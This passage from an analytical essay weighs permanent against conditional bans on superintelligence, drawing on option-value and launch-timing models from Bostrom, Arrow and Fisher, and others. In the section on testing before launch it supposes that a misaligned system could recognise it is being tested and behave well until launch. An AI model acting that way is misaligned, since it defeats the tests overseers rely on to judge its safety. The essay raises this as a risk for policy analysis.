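A ban can end because a state breaks it or because the states that adopted it decide superintelligence has become safe enough to build. A permanent refusal rules out the second ending, so it gives up the best later attempt as well as an attempt today.

The size of the loss depends on the alternative to refusing forever. In the earlier invented case, a hurried launch has a 20 per cent chance of alignment and a patient one has a 60 per cent chance. Refusing forever loses 0.43 compared with launching today. It loses 3.29 compared with waiting and then launching, the best available alternative, before subtracting anything for the wait. Refusing only for now loses nothing, because it leads to an attempt worth three times as much as today's.

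### The "now or never" reply

Yudkowsky, writing for Soares as well, argues that "now or never" is a false dichotomy. He is answering people who say humanity must risk building superintelligence soon because those dying now can't wait. He agrees that a delay would let people die whom a working superintelligence would have saved, but he expects a rushed one to kill them and everyone else.

Yudkowsky also lists what the dying could hope for instead. Researchers can keep looking for treatments, and he thinks they have barely begun to exploit gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Narrow AI can speed up that work. People can also have their brains preserved after their hearts stop, in the hope that later medicine will revive them. He reasons that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a properly preserved brain. He recommends preservation even to people who would risk everybody's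 life for their own immortality, because he thinks it offers them better odds than a rogue superintelligence.

A cure that arrives in thirty years helps someone with two years to live only if preservation works, and nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain. Suppose again that a hurried launch has a 20 per cent chance of success and a patient one 60 per cent. If revival depends on the patient launch succeeding, waiting gives this person better odds only if preservation works more than one time in three. If the hurried launch has a 2 per cent chance, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, the threshold falls to one time in thirty.

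Yudkowsky also describes the choice too starkly, as if rushing ahead were certain to kill everyone and taking the time to do the job properly were certain to succeed. A patient attempt could fail too, but his point still holds, because waiting can be the best choice even if it might fail.

Yudkowsky's proposal is less clearly temporary than this reply implies. He and Soares want superintelligence eventually, and they suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition. But Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose has no end date.

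The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for ending its ban. In the wording that Hardin gives, scientists must broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support going ahead. Many people seem to want a ban of this type. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The two conditions leave several questions open, including how broad the consensus must be, who would declare it, and how anyone would measure public support across countries.

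### What the option to lift a ban is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about developing wild land. Development may be irreversible, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later, when they may know more about its value. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing the chance to act on that information counts against developing now, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

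Suppose clearing a forest for a mine is worth 10. Left standing, the forest is worth 16 if one of its plants yields a valuable drug and nothing if it doesn't, and the chances are even. Its expected value is 8, so someone who had to decide once and for all would clear it. But suppose botanists will know in ten years whether the plant yields the drug, and the mine will still be worth 9 then. Waiting gives an even chance of keeping a forest worth 16 and an even chance of clearing it for 9, which averages 12.5. That is 2.5 more than clearing it now, because waiting allows a decision after the botanists report. If they were never going to report, or if the forest was likely to burn down first, there would be little or no reason to wait.

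A catastrophic launch of superintelligence would be irreversible in this sense, and so would a permanent ban if it really lasted. A conditional ban leaves the choice open, and the value of keeping it open depends on how well people can judge a claim that alignment is solved.

Let s be the chance that alignment can be solved at all. If it can, let d be the chance that people recognise a real solution and lift the ban, which replaces the tool-only world with a successful attempt and gains A − T. If it can't, let f be the chance that they accept a false solution and lift the ban anyway, which loses T − M. The gain from a conditional ban over a permanent one is then

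**sd(A − T) − (1 − s)f(T − M).**

In the standard example, with s = 0.5, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this is

0.5 × 0.8 × 6.15 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 2.41.

A permanent ban would give up nearly two and a half times the value of the tool-only world for the sake of avoiding a 5 per cent risk of a false solution. Now suppose that a good superintelligent future is worth only 3, so that A falls to 2.25, and that the chance of alignment being solvable is only 5 per cent, nearer to Yampolskiy's view. If people would also accept a false solution 30 per cent of the time, the gain is

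0.05 × 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 1 = −0.235,

and the permanent ban is better.

By the formula, a conditional ban is better than a permanent one when the probability that an announced alignment solution is real exceeds the break-even probability. In the first case, people lift the ban 45 per cent of the time, and the solution is real in 40 of those 45 cases, or 89 per cent, far above the break-even probability of 14 per cent. In the second case, they lift it 32.5 per cent of the time, and only 12 per cent of the announcements are true, while the break-even probability is 44 per cent. So if s is already above p\*, a conditional ban beats a permanent one whenever people are at least as likely to accept a real solution as a false one. Only those who doubt that alignment can be solved, or who see little to gain from solving it, can argue for a permanent ban.

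Stricter conditions lower both d and f. The table shows how much a strict test costs in each case.

| Test for lifting the ban | G = 10, s = 0.5 | G = 3, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.8, f = 0.3 | 2.31 | −0.235 |
| d = 0.8, f = 0.1 | 2.41 | −0.045 |
| d = 0.4, f = 0.01 | 1.225 | 0.016 |

Someone in the first column should dislike a test so strict that it misses half of the real solutions a looser one would catch, but someone in the second column should insist on it, because with a strict enough test even a sceptic does slightly better under a conditional ban than a permanent one. Requiring broad scientific consensus is probably closer to the strict end.

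Requiring public support has a different effect. If the public would approve 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the solution was real, d and f would both fall by 30 per cent, and so would the gain. A requirement unrelated to safety therefore can't turn a good conditional ban into a bad one. The reason to require public support is consent, which the formula doesn't include.

The formula makes several simplifications:

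- It treats waiting as free. If delay reduced the value of success by a fifth, because many people who would have benefited had died, the gain in the standard example would fall from 2.41 to about 1.84.
- It assumes that a false solution can win acceptance only in worlds where no real one exists. People could also accept a false solution and launch before researchers find the real one. If that happened 10 per cent of the time, the gain would be about 2.11.
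- It assumes that researchers eventually find any solution that exists, though they may not, especially if the ban restricts their work. Anyone who doubts it should use a lower d.
- It assumes that nobody breaks either ban, and that capture is as likely after a long wait as after a short one.

### When to launch

Suppose the risk of launching superintelligence falls a little each year, with no single moment at which someone solves alignment. The simplest answer to when to stop waiting comes from Binder. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first.

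Let x be the chance that a launch today would be catastrophic. Humanity reaches a good future only if it survives until the launch and the launch goes well, so the chance is

(chance of surviving until launch) × (1 − x).

Each year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion m, the background hazard, and raises the second. Waiting pays as long as the second factor grows faster than the first one shrinks. The "rate of safety improvement" is therefore the proportional rise in the chance of success. When that chance is already high, even a large proportional fall in x barely raises it. If x falls at a continuous rate r, the two rates are equal when rx / (1 − x) = m, or

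x = m / (m + r).

Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work cuts the risk x by 10 per cent a year, so that r is about 0.105. Humanity should then launch when x has fallen to about 0.9 per cent. If x starts at 50 per cent, this takes 38 years.

Bostrom's timing model has the same structure but counts the remaining years of people now alive, so he replaces the hazard to humanity with each person's risk of dying. In his go/no-go model this was 2.5 per cent a year without superintelligence (m₀) and 0.07 per cent with it (m₁). The best moment to launch is when x has fallen to

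x = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With the same 10 per cent yearly progress, this gives 19 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent, and a wait of 9 years instead of 38. The thresholds in the table come from this formula, and the delays come from Bostrom.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
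| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are under ten years, and both very fast and very slow progress favour an earlier launch. When progress is very fast, the work is soon done. When it is very slow, a year of waiting barely reduces the risk, and about one person in forty dies in the meantime. Long waits occur only when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is very high. The longest in this model is 58 years, for an initial risk of 99 per cent that falls by 0.1 per cent a year. If the risk never falls, the best choice is to launch immediately at a risk of 95 per cent and never to launch at 99, because the limit on acceptable risk in the go/no-go model lies between the two.

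Bostrom then varies people's preferences. With a 50 per cent risk and safety improving by 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent yearly discount on future life changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, because the distant centuries that justified hurrying now count for little. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Adding diminishing returns to longer life makes the best wait 4.4 years. When safety improves by 50 per cent a year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes. People's patience and caution therefore affect the best delay much more when progress is slow than when it is fast.

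These results conflict less with Yudkowsky and Soares's position than they first appear to. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's version with all three adjustments gives a wait of 46 years. Someone with a similar view of the danger should therefore want to wait decades, even if they care only about people now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object when the model favours launching after that wait, at a risk of about 60 per cent.

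### What a focus on people now alive leaves out

The gap between 9 years and 38 shows how much depends on whose future counts. Bostrom openly sets aside the perspective that includes everyone who might live in the future, and says the analysis he had planned from that perspective may never get done. That analysis might well reach the conclusion he argued for in 2003, that if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Häggström, who cares about future generations, objects that the newer calculation leaves that concern out.

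Even a modest concern for future generations can make a large difference, because the life expectancy of people now alive changes slowly around the launch date that maximises it. If the initial risk of extinction is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then by Bostrom's formula, launching after 9.4 years gives people now alive an average of about 910 more years of life, at a 19 per cent risk. Waiting 20 years gives them about 813 years and cuts the risk to 6 per cent. A generation willing to give up about a tenth of its expected life could therefore remove two thirds of the danger to future generations. Waiting the full 38 years would reduce the average to about 565 years, less than the 700 years people would get from launching at once.

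Waiting also harms some people now alive more than others. The old and the ill are the least able to wait, and Bostrom argues that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from an early launch. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date moves earlier. He considers one view that would move it later, on which a life is complete at about seventy and more years add little. On that view, an early launch offers less and threatens the young most, since the old have already lived complete lives. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

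People lose less by waiting if medicine improves in the meantime. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they might be better off delaying the launch for 50 years, because most of them could expect to live to see it. The medical alternatives that Yudkowsky lists are, in this respect, ways to reduce the loss from waiting.

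Brain preservation would have a similar effect, though Bostrom leaves it out of his models. Suppose everyone who died during the wait had a 50 per cent chance of revival after a successful launch, with the same 1,400 years ahead of them. In the case with a 50 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, the best delay would rise from 9 years to about 17. This chance of revival is invented, and very few people arrange to have their brains preserved.

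### Pausing late, and testing before launch

The most influential part of Bostrom's paper depends on dropping the unrealistic assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. He divides the time before launch into a first phase, when nobody can yet build AGI, and a second, when developers have a system they could launch but hold back. In the first phase, researchers have only weaker systems to study. In the second, they can probe the real system and use it to help with research, so he expects a burst of progress that fades as they solve the easier problems.

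In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five more years, and 2 per cent a year after that. A starting risk of 50 per cent falls to about 26 per cent in the first 1.3 years and only to about 20 per cent after five more, so the best pause is 1.3 years. If the risk starts at 80 per cent or higher, the best pause is 6.3 years, which lasts until the end of the 5 per cent period.

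The same assumption can favour speeding up the first phase. In another scenario, AGI would arrive in five years, and until then safety work cuts the risk by only 5 per cent a year. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and a planner can speed up development without limit, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom says that changing the arrival date much may be hard in practice.

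This argument for speed relies on a burst of progress that nobody has observed, because nobody has yet had such a system to study. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems too dangerous to make mistakes with, so they would presumably expect a much smaller burst. The argument also assumes that whoever builds AGI will be able to pause. Bostrom says the leading developer is currently only months ahead. If a company rushed through the first phase and found its rivals close behind, it might be unable to pause, and would then have given up the slow progress of the first phase for nothing.

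Another change brings the model closer to Arrow and Fisher's idea. So far, the planner knows the risk and only has to wait for it to fall. Bostrom now supposes that the planner doesn't know the risk when AGI arrives, and that the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a further 20 per cent, developers test the system, which fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk.

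The seven risk levels average 50 per cent. A system with a 1 per cent risk passes the first test 99 per cent of the time, and one with a 99 per cent risk passes it 1 per cent of the time. A pass makes the safe levels much more likely and lowers the average risk to about 20 per cent, while a failure raises it to about 80 per cent. These figures ignore the safety work done before the test. The best plan is therefore to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

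If AGI is available immediately, the best fixed plan is to launch any system after 3.9 years. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose initial risk is 1 per cent and 8.9 years for one at 99 per cent. Across all systems, tests raise the average wait to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In a scenario where later safety work goes faster, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk at launch, because safe systems no longer wait as long as dangerous ones.

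The benefit of testing is small, at most 3.6 per cent of the planner's expected utility in any of the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to the weak and infrequent tests he assumes, and says that real tests could also guide further safety work. But he also assumes that a dangerous system usually fails its tests, which favours testing. A misaligned system that understood it was being tested could behave well until launch. Passing would then be weak evidence against the danger that matters most, and f would be higher in the formula for a conditional ban. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

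### Lifted too soon, or never lifted

The best argument for a permanent ban is that decision-makers might ignore the results of alignment research. People who want to build superintelligence would have a strong incentive to announce that they had solved alignment, and governments that feared their rivals would have a reason to believe them. Such claims could get a conditional ban lifted.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a claim like this could undo an agreement even if it were false. Between two equal states in a winner-take-all contest, each keeps to a mutual pause if it puts the cost of a catastrophe, C, above 1.6, given a 15 per cent risk from racing. If a claimed solution convinced both governments that the risk was only 5 per cent, C would have to exceed 2.9 for pausing to be worthwhile, so a government with C = 2 that had been keeping to the agreement would start to race. Roussel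 and colleagues stress that states act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one.

False claims would also have many chances to succeed. If developers made one every ten years, and each had a 2 per cent chance of convincing the authorities, the chance that at least one would succeed within two centuries would be about 33 per cent. Over a long enough period, f could therefore reach the 30 per cent that made permanence better in the second example, even if the authorities judged every claim carefully.

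But a permanent ban faces the same pressure. The governments that adopted it can repeal it, and a frightened or ambitious leader may ignore it even though it allows no exceptions. Suppose people would wrongly abandon a permanent ban 20 per cent of the time and a conditional one 30 per cent of the time. In the second example, the expected loss from abandoning the permanent ban would be 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, which would reduce the advantage of permanence from 0.235 to 0.045. Calling a ban permanent helps only as far as it makes people less likely to lift it by mistake, perhaps because a rule without exceptions is easier to defend than one that needs interpreting.

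Bostrom worries about the opposite failure, in which governments introduce a short pause to give safety work time to catch up, and it "calcifies into a de facto permaban" or they keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He suggests this could happen because people discount immediate costs far more steeply than distant ones, so they postpone the launch each time the date arrives, as a swimmer resolves to get into cold water and then keeps putting it off. It could also happen without any such inconsistency. If the people in charge are always neither very old nor very ill, it may always suit them to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same interest has replaced them.

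Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and that the danger is greater under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The risk therefore depends on the type of pause. When a leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. Governments can sustain a moratorium for longer, and he thinks one is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to last forever, since no competitor could end it. He sees some promise in a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

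The worst hardening can do is turn a conditional ban into a permanent one, so it never makes a permanent ban the better choice. It does affect the choice between a conditional ban and no ban, because it lowers d in the formula, the chance that a real solution leads to lifting the ban. Suppose s = 0.6 and f = 0.1, with the other values of the standard example. For someone who gives a hurried launch a 20 per cent chance of alignment, the conditional ban is better as long as d is above about 0.13, so they could support a ban that would probably never lift. If they gave the hurried launch a 50 per cent chance, d would have to be above 0.71.

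An expiry date would make a temporary ban less likely to become permanent, because someone would have to argue for each renewal. It would also regularly give those who wanted to launch a superintelligence a chance to let the ban lapse without having to prove anything.
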